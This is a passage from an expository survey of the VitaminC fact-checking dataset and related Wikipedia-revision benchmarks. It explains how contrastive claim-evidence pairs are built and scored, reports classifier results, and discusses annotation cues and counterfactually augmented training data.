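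To cover such cases, the annotators worked from FEVER examples, using much the same method as for the Symmetric Test Set. They edited the evidence sentence to reverse the verdict on the original claim, then wrote a second claim whose verdict was the opposite of the first claim's under both versions of the sentence. The synthetic examples are therefore split exactly evenly between "supports" and "refutes", and none are labelled "not enough information".

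The synthetic pairs have a very different mix of subjects from the real ones. Schuster and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 claims of each kind by hand:

| What the claim is about | Real revisions | Synthetic revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 48% | 9% |
| Entities, such as people and places | 23% | 58% |

With 100 claims, a figure of 48 per cent could be off by about ten points either way, but chance cannot explain differences this large. A later count of the whole corpus supports the figure for quantities. Aarnes and Setty used a program to compare the numbers in the two versions of each sentence and found that about 47 per cent of the real revisions change a number. The median evidence sentence has 26 words, so in many of these pairs the verdict depends on one word in about 26.

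Case counts and sales figures change often, and the automatic filter may have raised their share further. It was trained on labels from Yang and colleagues, whose definition of a fact update lists numbers, dates and scores first, so it may have missed other kinds of factual edits.

Because the real and synthetic pairs differ in subject, a single score on all of VitaminC would combine two different tests. The real pairs often require the model to compare amounts, while most of the synthetic ones require it to notice a changed name. Schuster and colleagues report the two scores separately, and their models did worse on the real pairs.

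### Telling factual edits from cosmetic ones

While selecting the revisions, the annotators also labelled 197,615 sentence edits as not factual. Schuster and colleagues used these labels, along with those for the accepted edits, to create a separate task called factual revision flagging. The model receives the two versions of a sentence, without a claim, and classifies whether the edit changed a fact. A model that did this well could direct Wikipedia's volunteers to the edits that most need checking and help keep other articles, including those in other languages, consistent with an updated page.

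The simplest method that Schuster and colleagues tried is edit distance, which measures how much a text must change to become another. Large edits are classified as factual and small ones as cosmetic. This rule is weak because a small edit can change a fact. Changing the German case count from 349 to 444 takes two character substitutions, far fewer edits than it takes to change "seriousness" to "severity".

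The rule had worked somewhat better in earlier research. In *User Edits Classification Using Document Revision Histories*, Bronner and Monz (2012) separated factual edits from "fluency" edits, which improve only style or readability. They labelled 2,008 edits, about half of each kind. The rule that an edit is factual if it changes more than four characters classified 76 per cent of them correctly. It missed 179 of the 1,000 factual edits, which changed four characters or fewer.

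Bronner and Monz raised accuracy to 87 per cent by adding features such as parts of speech, names and the values of numbers. For instance, changing "100" to "200" changes the value, but changing "100" to "hundred" does not. Their annotators could not clearly agree on 234 of the 2,676 edits, so some of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

On VitaminC, edit distance did worse, perhaps because the BERT filter had already removed most of the obviously cosmetic edits. The table gives each method's AUC and F1. AUC is the percentage chance that the method ranks a random factual edit above a random cosmetic one, so guessing gives 50. F1 is averaged over the two kinds of edit.

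| Method | Input | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Both sentences | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| ALBERT trained on PAWS | Both sentences | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| Averaged word vectors, trained on VitaminC | Changed words | 79.9 | 68.6 |
| ALBERT trained on VitaminC | Changed words | 89.9 | 81.2 |
| ALBERT trained on VitaminC | Both sentences | 92.0 | 83.2 |

The changed words evidently contain most of the information, since adding the rest of both sentences improved F1 by only two points. The method that averaged the vectors of those words scored nearly 13 points lower than ALBERT on the same input. Averaging loses the order of the words and much of their relation to each other.

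The poor result in the second row is more surprising. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced 108,463 sentence pairs to teach models that sentences with nearly the same words can differ in meaning. The standard example is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERT classified only 33 per cent of the pairs made from online questions correctly before training on such pairs, and 85 per cent after about 12,000 of them were added to its training data. The ALBERT model in the table had reached an F1 of 93 on PAWS's test data, yet it did no better than edit distance on real edits.

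Schuster and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way PAWS alters sentences. Zhang and colleagues made most of the pairs with different meanings using a program that swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as names, within a sentence, so the altered sentence contains exactly the same words as the original. A language model scored the results for naturalness. To get more pairs with the same meaning, they translated sentences into German and back, which can introduce new words. People judged 95 per cent of the back-translated Wikipedia pairs to be paraphrases.

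In PAWS, a difference in meaning usually comes from swapping words, while a new word usually doesn't change the meaning. When a Wikipedia editor changes 349 to 444, the word order stays the same, but the new number changes the fact. A model can become very good at detecting swaps without learning much about replacements like this one.

### Other datasets made from edits

A decade before VitaminC, Zanzotto and Pennacchiotti (2010) saw that Wikipedia edits could be used to test inference. In *Expanding textual entailment corpora from Wikipedia using co-training*, they used the two versions of a sentence as premise and hypothesis. They argued that word overlap would not reveal whether one version entails the other, because it is high either way. In one of their examples, an editor inserted "according to its own site" into a sentence that called an organisation the only one of its kind in Europe.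 The old sentence does not entail the new one, although the two share nearly all their words.

They labelled 2,000 such pairs by hand and discarded about 19 per cent for vandalism or bad grammar, which left 945 entailments and 669 non-entailments. Their design has no separate claim. VitaminC's annotators wrote one, so they could keep the claim fixed while the evidence changed.

Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018) built the largest collection, *WikiAtomicEdits*, which has 43 million edits in eight languages. Their program compared each sentence with nearby sentences in a later version of the page and picked the most similar one. It kept the pair only if an editor had inserted or deleted a single unbroken phrase. That rule excludes the German edit, which replaces one number with another.

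Faruqui and colleagues built their corpus to study what people add when they revise, and it contains no claims or verdicts. In a sample of 100 English insertions, 43 added new information and 24 refined what was already there, for example by calling a history of abuse "apparent". Another 13 were spam, vandalism or mistakes. Edits like these are why VitaminC needed human checking after the automatic filter.

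Since 2021, researchers have used revisions for several other purposes, each of which leads to a different kind of pair. The closest to VitaminC is a set of 710 examples in *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation* (2022), taken from edits that replaced one sentence and its reference with another sentence and a different reference. A model should rate a sentence higher when given that sentence's source than when given the other sentence's source. As in VitaminC, the text to be judged stays the same while the evidence changes, but here the text comes from Wikipedia and the evidence is an outside document. Nobody has to write a claim, though the two sources may differ in many ways besides the fact in question.

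*FRUIT* (2021) and *DocMEdit* (2025) compare snapshots of Wikipedia from two different times. In *FRUIT*, the model must update an article with new information, and a program filters out stylistic edits and matches each updated sentence to evidence. *DocMEdit* tests methods of changing what a language model has stored. It uses the introductions of articles from November 2023 and November 2024 and keeps an update only if it adds at least one entity. This filter favours new names, whereas almost half of VitaminC's real revisions change a number.

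*HelloFresh* (2024) tests whether a model can judge if a proposed edit is correct and should be accepted. The model receives the paragraph, the deleted and added text, and summaries of web articles. This task is closer to an editor's work than VitaminC's, but a wrong answer may come from a poor search or poor judgement.

Other recent datasets also classify edits. *WikiSTAR* (2026) sorts changes to sections of scientific articles using ten labels designed by experts, and human annotators labelled the edits in its benchmark. The article on AI alone has had more than 18,000 section edits, few of them scientifically significant. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) classifies edits to news stories, using categories that the researchers developed with two journalists and a copy editor, and tries to predict which facts will change. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of such datasets, found that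 most draw on Wikipedia, academic writing or student essays. In all of these, the label describes the edit, not the relation between a sentence and a claim.

Outside English, researchers have mostly built fact-checking datasets without using Wikipedia revisions. *XFEVER* (2023) machine-translated FEVER's claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and had professionals translate 600 pairs as a check. CsFEVER, from *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), keeps FEVER's labels but replaces the English evidence with the corresponding Czech Wikipedia articles, which may not contain the same facts. *CFEVER* (2024) follows FEVER's format with evidence from Chinese Wikipedia, and its annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79.

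Edits in other languages are available, but not always in large numbers or of the right kind. *WETBench* (2025) collected sentences before and after edits meant to make them more neutral, and found 286,626 pairs in English, 7,877 in Portuguese and 1,185 in Vietnamese. *WikiAtomicEdits* has more edits, with 5.2 million in German and 3.5 million in Japanese, but someone would still have to find the factual ones and write the claims.

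## Why pairs defeat simple cues, and how they are scored

VitaminC's annotators wrote two opposed claims for an edit where they could, even though a single claim is enough to make a model change its verdict. The second claim balances the evidence sentences. If we add an opposite claim to the German example, the four combinations are:

| | Before: 349 cases | After: 444 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Germany has had more than 400 confirmed cases. | refutes | supports |
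| Germany has had fewer than 400 confirmed cases. | supports | refutes |

As in the Magic Johnson and Prius examples, each claim and each sentence occurs once with each verdict, so a model that sees only one of the two texts cannot beat 50 per cent. Recalling a case count from training does not help either, because both items in a row share that count, and using it will give the wrong verdict on one item if it gives the right verdict on the other. Without the second claim, the newer sentence would occur only with "supports", and a model might learn to associate larger case counts with that verdict.

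Adding up separate clues from the two texts does not work either. Suppose a model gives the claims scores f₁ and f₂ and the sentences scores g₁ and g₂, and answers "supports" when the claim's score plus the sentence's score is above zero. To get both "supports" verdicts right, f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁ must be positive. To get both "refutes" verdicts right, f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂ must be zero or less. But each pair of sums adds up to f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂, which cannot be both positive and not positive, so the model gets at most three of the four verdicts right. To get all four, it needs a feature that depends on both texts, such as whether the number in the sentence is above the limit in the claim.

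### Where real revisions fall short

VitaminC's synthetic revisions all fit this table, but many of the real ones do not. An edit that only added a fact has just one claim. Its row is still balanced between "supports" and another verdict, but the columns are not. The longer sentence goes with "supports" and the shorter one with "not enough information", so a model might do well by using sentence length. Counting the words each sentence shares with the claim could also work, because the sentence without the fact probably shares fewer.

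Schuster and colleagues tested for cues in the claims by training a claim-only classifier on VitaminC's real revisions. It scored 50 per cent, the same as always answering "supports", whereas the claim-only BERT on FEVER had scored nearly 62. Almost every VitaminC claim occurs once with a sentence that supports it and once with a sentence that does not, which limits any claim-only model to about 50 per cent, whatever phrases the claims contain. The result confirms that the pairing works as intended, but it does not rule out phrases that hint at whether a claim's other verdict is "refutes" or "not enough information". A model that also reads the evidence could use such a hint.

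Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain a trivial shortcut even when a model given only part of the input fails. They copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only the hypothesis then does no better than chance, but one that sees the premise can read the answer there. In a second version, they split the label into two code words, one in each text, so that neither text alone reveals it.

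They also found such a cue in the original SNLI data. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6. In one example that the classifier got right only with the extra word, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying. The word does not contradict the hypothesis, but in similar training examples, children were smiling at a camera.

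*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful claim-only classifier shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. Researchers can test whether a model that receives both the claim and the evidence is ignoring one of them by changing that text and seeing how the model responds. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this approach for natural language inference. In a revision pair, the text that changes is the evidence.

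Aarnes and Setty avoid undecided claims by dropping every item labelled "not enough information". They also keep only revisions that change a number, which leaves 11,887 test items. These include 5,227 contrastive pairs, or 10,454 items if no item belongs to two pairs. In that case, nearly all of the other 1,433 items must be "supports" items whose paired item is missing, since the set has 6,650 "supports" items and 5,237 "refutes" items. Always answering "supports" would get 56 per cent of the items right but none of the pairs.

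### Item accuracy, flip rate and pair accuracy

There are three common ways to score a model on contrastive pairs. Item accuracy, A, is the share of single items with a correct verdict. The flip rate, F, is the share of pairs on which the model changes its verdict when the evidence changes, whether or not the verdicts are correct. Pair accuracy, P, is the share of pairs on which both verdicts are correct.

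With only two verdicts, "supports" and "refutes", three error shares determine all of these scores:

- e_R is the share of pairs on which the model wrongly refutes the claim, given the supporting sentence.
- e_C is the share on which it wrongly confirms the claim, given the refuting sentence.
- e_B is the share on which it makes both mistakes.

Each pair contains two items, so the share of wrong items is half the sum of e_R and e_C:

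A = 1 − (e_R + e_C)/2

To get pair accuracy, subtract the pairs with at least one mistake from the total. Subtracting both e_R and e_C removes the pairs with two mistakes twice, so e_B has to go back in once:

P = 1 − e_R − e_C + e_B

A model with two possible verdicts changes its answer either when it gets both items right or when it gets both wrong:

F = P + e_B

The first two formulas give P = 2A − 1 + e_B. Since e_B cannot be negative, P is at least 2A − 1. Nor can e_B be larger than e_R or e_C, so it is at most their average, which is 1 − A. Therefore

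2A − 1 ≤ P ≤ A

and P cannot fall below zero. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, reach the same limits by counting correct items. At 90 per cent item accuracy, pair accuracy must lie between 80 and 90 per cent, so it adds fairly little. At 60 per cent, it can be anywhere from 20 to 60.

The formulas also give P = (2A − 1 + F)/2, so a reader who knows item accuracy and the flip rate on the same pairs can calculate pair accuracy. This equation does not hold with three verdicts. A model might correctly answer "supports" for one sentence and wrongly answer "not enough information" for the other, which counts as a flip although only one answer is right. The limits on P still hold, because they depend only on which answers are right.

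Schuster and colleagues report flip rates, while Aarnes and Setty report pair accuracy along with e_R and e_C. A high flip rate is harder to interpret than a high pair accuracy, because a model that got every item wrong would have a flip rate of 100 per cent. Guessing at random between two verdicts gives a flip rate of 50 per cent and a pair accuracy of 25 per cent.

### Three imaginary models

Suppose a test has 100 pairs. In 75 of them, the claim states a limit that appears in neither sentence, such as "more than 400". In another 20, the claim copies the number from the sentence that supports it, as in "Germany has had 444 confirmed cases". In the last five, it copies the number from the sentence that refutes it, as in "more than 349 cases", which the old count of 349 refutes and the new count of 444 supports.

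The first model ignores the evidence. The second answers "supports" if the claim's words also appear in the sentence, including any number except one the claim uses only as a limit. For simplicity, we assume that it answers "supports" for both versions when neither contains the claim's number. The third model reads both texts properly but makes a mistake on a random 10 per cent of items.

| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Item accuracy | Flip rate | Pair accuracy |
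|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Matches words | 20 | 75 | 5 | 57.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Reads, with random errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 90% | 82% | 81% |

The first model gives both items in a pair the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. Its item accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as guessing, but its pair accuracy is zero, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

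The word-matching model passes only the 20 pairs in which the claim copies the supporting number. If every claim in the test did this, the model would score 100 per cent on all three measures without being able to interpret "more than". It gets both verdicts wrong on the five pairs in which the claim copies the refuting number, but these pairs also count towards the flip rate because the verdict changes.

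The third model makes both mistakes on about one pair in 100, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An error rate of 10 per cent makes it fail 19 pairs in 100, so a model with a pair accuracy of 81 per cent may still read fairly reliably.

How well word matching works on VitaminC depends on how often the claims copy a number. *TRUE* (2022), which compares methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.362 for VitaminC's supported claims and 0.290 for the others, so word matching keeps a small advantage. The averages do not show how much of this advantage comes from copied numbers and how much from sentences that lack the fact altogether.

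### Contrast sets

Researchers had used small edits to test language models before VitaminC. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues proposed that dataset builders also edit some of their test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's "contrast consistency" is the share of sets in which it gets every item right, which equals pair accuracy when each set has two items.

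The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and most edits took one to three minutes. On IMDb film reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent on the original test to 84.2 per cent on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8 per cent. On NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence correctly describes two pictures, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 61.1 per cent, and its consistency was only 30.1 per cent. They also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that others had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so harder items probably explain only part of the models' losses.

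The most striking result came from testing a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3 per cent of such pairs. Its output mostly seemed to depend on the words "demanded talks with" and not on what came next, much as a fact-checking model's output can depend on the claim alone.

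Johnson and Marasović use "relative consistency" to distinguish this behaviour from ordinary inaccuracy. It is the share of all possible arrangements of the model's correct items over the pairs that give no more fully correct pairs than the model got. The parser's relative consistency was close to zero. With its average accuracy of about 55 per cent, random placement would give a pair accuracy of roughly 0.55², or 30 per cent, so its errors were spread over far more pairs than one would expect by chance. A reading-comprehension model with almost the same pair accuracy, 17.6 per cent, but an item accuracy of only 40 per cent, had a relative consistency of 97.8 per cent.

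A higher relative consistency does not mean a better model. In another of their examples, one model gets 130 of 200 items and 45 of 100 pairs right, while a second gets 150 items and 55 pairs. The second is more useful, but its relative consistency is only 37.1 per cent, against 93.0 for the first. This is because placing their correct answers at random would give the second model about 56 pairs and the first about 42. The calculation also treats all items as equally hard. Real items are not, so a high value may only mean that the difficult items come in the same pairs.

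### "Competency Problems"

The two-by-two table removes cues from each text without anyone having to list them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turn this idea into a general standard for language tests. They argue that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the correct label. With two labels, the condition for every feature xᵢ is

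p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with a positive opinion, but readers know it can be negated or used sarcastically. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often it appears in positive and negative reviews, which is different from understanding the review.

In the paper's model of how cues arise, a writer starts from balanced examples but discards, with probability r, any example that combines feature xᵢ with label 0, and draws another. The share of label 1 among the remaining examples with that feature is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it. A word that occurs with one label 55 per cent of the time is only one standard error from an even split after 100 occurrences, but ten standard errors away after 10,000.

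Whether editing removes such cues depends on how often the edits change the label. Suppose 80 per cent of the texts containing a certain word are labelled "positive", and editors leave the word in place. If they change the label every time, only 20 per cent of the edited texts are positive, so the cue has reversed. If they change it half the time, the share is 50 per cent. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend changing the label in about half of all edits. Their proof assumes that edits to different features are independent, which they concede is unrealistic for human editors.

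They checked the prediction on two of the earlier contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the edits for the typical word changed the label a little under half the time, and almost all the detectable single-word cues disappeared. The IMDb edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

VitaminC's edits also change the verdict every time, but the dataset keeps both versions. In the example above, pooling the original texts with an equal number of edited ones gives (80 + 20)/2, or 50 per cent. Removing duplicate claims can accidentally destroy this balance. Aarnes and Setty found that their software, which removed such duplicates from training data, would have cut a sample of 16,000 VitaminC items to 7,987 by discarding one version of every pair. They changed it to treat items as duplicates only if both the claim and the label matched.

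Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four phrases and then get "not very good" wrong. Also balancing all combinations of words would leave nothing to learn. The table of claims and sentences has the same structure. Some combination of claim and evidence must predict the verdict, or the task would be impossible, and word overlap is one such combination.

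They also argue that models need default assumptions, for example about who is president when a question gives no date. This objection is weaker when a model checks a claim against a given sentence, because the verdict should follow the sentence even if it contradicts what the model learned in training.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether every correlation is equally suspect. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model should ignore only the correlation with "pizza", and telling the two apart requires knowing the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise argues that the label often does depend on the features that correlate with it. An edit from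 349 to 444 avoids much of this dispute because people have checked that changing the number changes the verdict on the claim.

### What a model can still get wrong

A model that passes a pair cannot have based both verdicts on the claim alone, on a remembered fact alone, or on words that the two sentences share. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this kind of test a sensitivity test, because it makes a small change that should alter the answer. A revision pair is not an invariance test, which makes a change that should not alter the answer, so a model could pass the pair and still change its verdict after an edit that does not affect whether the claim is true.

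Passing also does not show that the model made the right comparison. Suppose it confirms the claim "more than 400 cases" whenever the number in the sentence exceeds some threshold t. It passes the German pair if

349 ≤ t < 444

A model with t = 360 would pass, although it would wrongly confirm the claim for a sentence that gives 380 cases. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets in general can reveal a wrong boundary but cannot confirm a right one, because nobody can label every possible input near an item. A pair with counts of 399 and 401 would test this claim much more strictly, but in real revisions the size of the change depends on what Wikipedia's editors happened to write.

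## Classifiers before and after training on revision pairs

Revision pairs can be used to train classifiers as well as test them. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge on several combinations of FEVER, MNLI and VitaminC, and compared the resulting classifiers on the same tests. They repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that every classifier trained for the same number of steps. All figures in the table are percentages.

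| Model and training data | FEVER | Real revisions | Synthetic revisions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, FEVER | 95.1 | 54.8 | 79.2 | 55.5 |
| Base, FEVER and MNLI | 95.6 | 55.9 | 82.3 | 61.9 |
| Base, VitaminC | 74.6 | 86.2 | 89.8 | 84.1 |
| Base, VitaminC and FEVER | 94.2 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Xlarge, FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| Xlarge, FEVER and MNLI | 96.8 | 61.2 | 86.8 | 70.4 |
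| Xlarge, VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 89.6 |
| Xlarge, VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

Trained on FEVER alone, the smaller model judged 95 per cent of FEVER's test items correctly but only 55 per cent of the real revisions, where always answering "supports" would score 50 per cent. The larger model did four points better on the revisions. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the two models' accuracy on real revisions to 86 and 89 per cent and lowered their accuracy on FEVER by less than a point each. Adding MNLI instead, which also has hundreds of thousands of examples, raised accuracy on the revisions by only one point for the smaller model and less than three for the larger.

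All the models did better on synthetic revisions than on real ones, but the scores are not directly comparable because the synthetic pairs have two possible verdicts and the real ones have three. Training on FEVER also prepares models poorly for the third verdict, "not enough information". For FEVER claims with that verdict, Schuster and colleagues used a random sentence from the article that a keyword search ranked highest, whereas VitaminC uses a sentence that lacks only the fact in question.

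Still, the third verdict cannot explain the whole difference. It applies to 21 per cent of the real test items. Even if the smaller FEVER-trained model got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be only 69 per cent (54.8 / 0.789), ten points below its score on synthetic revisions.

The flip rate is the share of claims on which a model changed its verdict when it received a contrasting sentence, whether or not the new verdict was right. The rates here come from FEVER claims, not from claims about real revisions. Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raised the flip rate from 56 to 86 per cent for the smaller model and from 65 to 91 per cent for the larger.

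These flip rates and the accuracy figures for synthetic revisions must cover different items, so a reader also cannot combine them to calculate pair accuracy. One model has an item accuracy of 79.2 per cent. If its flip rate covered the same items, at least 2 × 79.2 − 100, or 58.4 per cent, of the pairs would be entirely correct. Every correct pair is a flip, so the flip rate would be at least 58.4 per cent, but it is 55.5 per cent. The items differ perhaps because the flip test left out the second claims that annotators wrote for the synthetic revisions.

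### Tests from other sources

VitaminC's test claims came from the same annotators as its training claims, so a model might do well on them partly by learning those annotators' habits. Schuster and colleagues also tried their classifiers on sets that researchers had built to mislead models. These are the results for the larger ALBERT, again in per cent:

| Training data | Adversarial FEVER claims | Symmetric Test Set | Adversarial inference (ANLI) |
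|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 72.6 | 87.1 | 36.0 |
| MNLI | 53.5 | 78.7 | 36.4 |
| VitaminC | 82.5 | 94.8 | 42.7 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 80.9 | 94.8 | 40.3 |
| VitaminC and MNLI | 80.8 | 94.8 | 40.1 |

The adversarial FEVER claims come from a competition in which teams tried to write claims that FEVER-trained models would get wrong. A model trained on VitaminC scored ten points higher on them than one trained on FEVER, although the claims were written for the FEVER task. Training on both datasets gave a slightly lower score than training on VitaminC alone. The smaller ALBERT model showed the same pattern, scoring 62.0 per cent after training on FEVER, 71.4 after training on VitaminC and 68.8 after training on both.

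ANLI is a set of inference items collected in three rounds. In each round, crowd workers wrote items to fool a newly trained model. With three labels, chance is about 33 per cent, so the FEVER-trained model's accuracy of 36 per cent was close to guessing. Training on VitaminC raised this to 43 per cent, but the model still got most items wrong. For a model already trained on inference data, the gain was smaller, from 36.4 to 40.1 per cent.

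Training on VitaminC also helped with ordinary inference. Without training on MNLI, the larger model scored 79 per cent on it after training on VitaminC, compared with 38 per cent after training on FEVER. But adding VitaminC to MNLI's own training data raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.1 points.

The largest gain came on the smallest test, 186 FEVER claims that researchers had rewritten to include words known to mislead models. Training on VitaminC instead of FEVER raised the smaller ALBERT's accuracy from 3 to 87 per cent and the larger one's from 33 to 67, though the larger model reached 73 when trained on MNLI alone. Schuster and colleagues warn that results on so few claims vary widely.

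In a further experiment, Schuster and colleagues mixed supported and refuted examples from FEVER and VitaminC in different proportions, keeping each training set at 100,000 examples, and trained three times on each mixture. The larger VitaminC's share, the better the models did on the adversarial claims and the Symmetric Test Set. So the improvement does not depend on having more examples. It may not come entirely from the pairing, however, because VitaminC's claims also differ from FEVER's in subject and wording. Isolating the effect of pairing would require comparing models trained on complete VitaminC pairs with models trained on an equal number of VitaminC items from separate pairs.

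### Which words decide the verdict

An edit also shows which words in a sentence matter. Schuster and colleagues used this to train a model to identify the words in the evidence that determine the verdict, defined as the smallest set that, when hidden, changes the verdict to "not enough information". For example, hiding "349" in the older German sentence makes it impossible to tell from that sentence whether there were more than 400 cases, so "349" is the correct answer for that claim.

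More formally, let the evidence sentence s have n words, and let mᵢ be 1 if word i is hidden and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimise

Σᵢ mᵢ, subject to f(c, s with mask m) = not enough information

Trying every possible mask would take too long, so a second ALBERT model learns to choose one while the verdict classifier stays fixed. Its training lowers

−log p(not enough information) + (λ/n) Σᵢ mᵢ

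The first term is small when the classifier is confident that the remaining words do not settle the claim. The second adds a penalty for each hidden word, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Without the second term, the model could hide the whole sentence.

This version of the method uses no labelled words. A second version adds a term that rewards the model for choosing the words the Wikipedia editor removed or replaced, ignoring common function words. Schuster and colleagues compared the words each version chose with those people had marked in 300 examples, half from real revisions. Learning from the edits raised the F1 score from 37 to 47.

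Most of the gain came from finding more of the words that people had marked. Recall, the share of those words that the model found, rose from 47 to 66 per cent. Precision, the share of the model's chosen words that people had also marked, rose only from 31 to 37 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the words it chose were still unmarked.

One likely reason is that editors often change more than the claim requires. In the Prius example, the editor changed the hybrid's sales, its share of the total, the total itself and the month, but the first two are enough to settle the claim. A model that learned to reproduce the edit perfectly would also pick out the total and the month.

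### Deleting information from the evidence

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, tests whether models withhold judgement, as they should, when the deciding words are missing. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three datasets: FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, whose claims need evidence from several articles. They then took test items that all three models had judged correctly and deleted from the evidence either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date, an adverb or a subordinate clause, keeping the remaining text grammatical. Without the year, for instance, a sentence about when a film came out may no longer refute a claim that gives the wrong year.

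The researchers sorted the shortened items by the models' answers and took 1,000 from each of three groups. Crowd workers then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. When all three models answered "not enough information", the workers agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three treated the evidence as still sufficient, the workers found that something essential was missing in 430 of 1,000. The models' mistakes were therefore mostly verdicts given without enough evidence. Because the researchers took the same number of items from each group, 43 per cent is not the error rate for deletions in general.

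The models detected missing dates most often, in 63 per cent of cases, followed by missing numbers. They detected missing adverbs least often, in 21 per cent. The result for numbers is mildly encouraging for tests on revisions, where the deciding word is often a number.

The VitaminC models had the fewest failures of this kind, 49 out of 200, and Atanasova and colleagues suggest that contrastive pairs helped. But the FEVER models had 51 out of 200 when only a phrase was deleted, as with VitaminC, so there is little difference to explain. The higher counts, 119 for FEVER and 156 for HoVer, came from deleting whole sentences, which was not possible with VitaminC's single-sentence evidence.

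Training on deletions worked better. The researchers deleted phrases from the training evidence and labelled the result "not enough information" if two other models agreed that it no longer settled the claim. They also added a distracting sentence from the same article to the original evidence and kept the old label. They used the distracting sentence alone as another example of insufficient evidence. For the models trained on VitaminC, F1 on the shortened test items rose from 59 to 73 for BERT, from 69 to 76 for RoBERTa and from 67 to 75 for ALBERT. Their scores on VitaminC's ordinary test rose by about a point or less.

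Another test replaced the evidence with the most similar-looking evidence for a different claim. Before the extra training, the VitaminC models recognised this as insufficient in 70 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 82 to 85 per cent for the FEVER models on FEVER. VitaminC's evidence nearly always concerns the subject of the claim, so the models were trained on few irrelevant sentences. The test may also understate their accuracy, because two VitaminC claims about the same edit share their evidence, and a sentence borrowed from one claim might well support or refute the other.

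### The dispute over training on edited examples

VitaminC is an example of a more general method, usually called counterfactually augmented data. The edits are like those in a contrast set, but researchers add the edited examples to the training data. Supporters expect a model to learn which words matter by comparing the original and edited versions. Critics have found that training on these examples is often no better than training on the same number of ordinary ones.

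Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, made the early case for the method. They paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs, without any unnecessary changes, until a different label applied. For SNLI, some workers edited the premise and others the hypothesis. The table shows BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on different parts of the data:

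| Training examples | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All of the above, 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The premise corresponds to the evidence in fact-checking, so the middle column is closest to a test on Wikipedia revisions. In that column, a model trained on 8,300 examples that included edits scored ten points higher than one trained on half a million ordinary examples. Training on edited hypotheses helped much less than training on edited premises, with a score of 47.4 per cent compared with 66.3 per cent. A model that can handle changes to the claim may still handle changes to the evidence badly.

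In *CrossAug*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) found the same asymmetry in fact-checking, using edits made by a program. A language model rewrites a supported FEVER claim so that the evidence refutes it, for example by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days" in a claim about the filming of *Little Miss Sunshine*. The program then looks for the replaced words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. The two claims and two evidence sentences combine into four pairs, as in the Symmetric Test Set. If the substitution involves more than three words, the program leaves the evidence unchanged, because longer replacements often produce nonsense.

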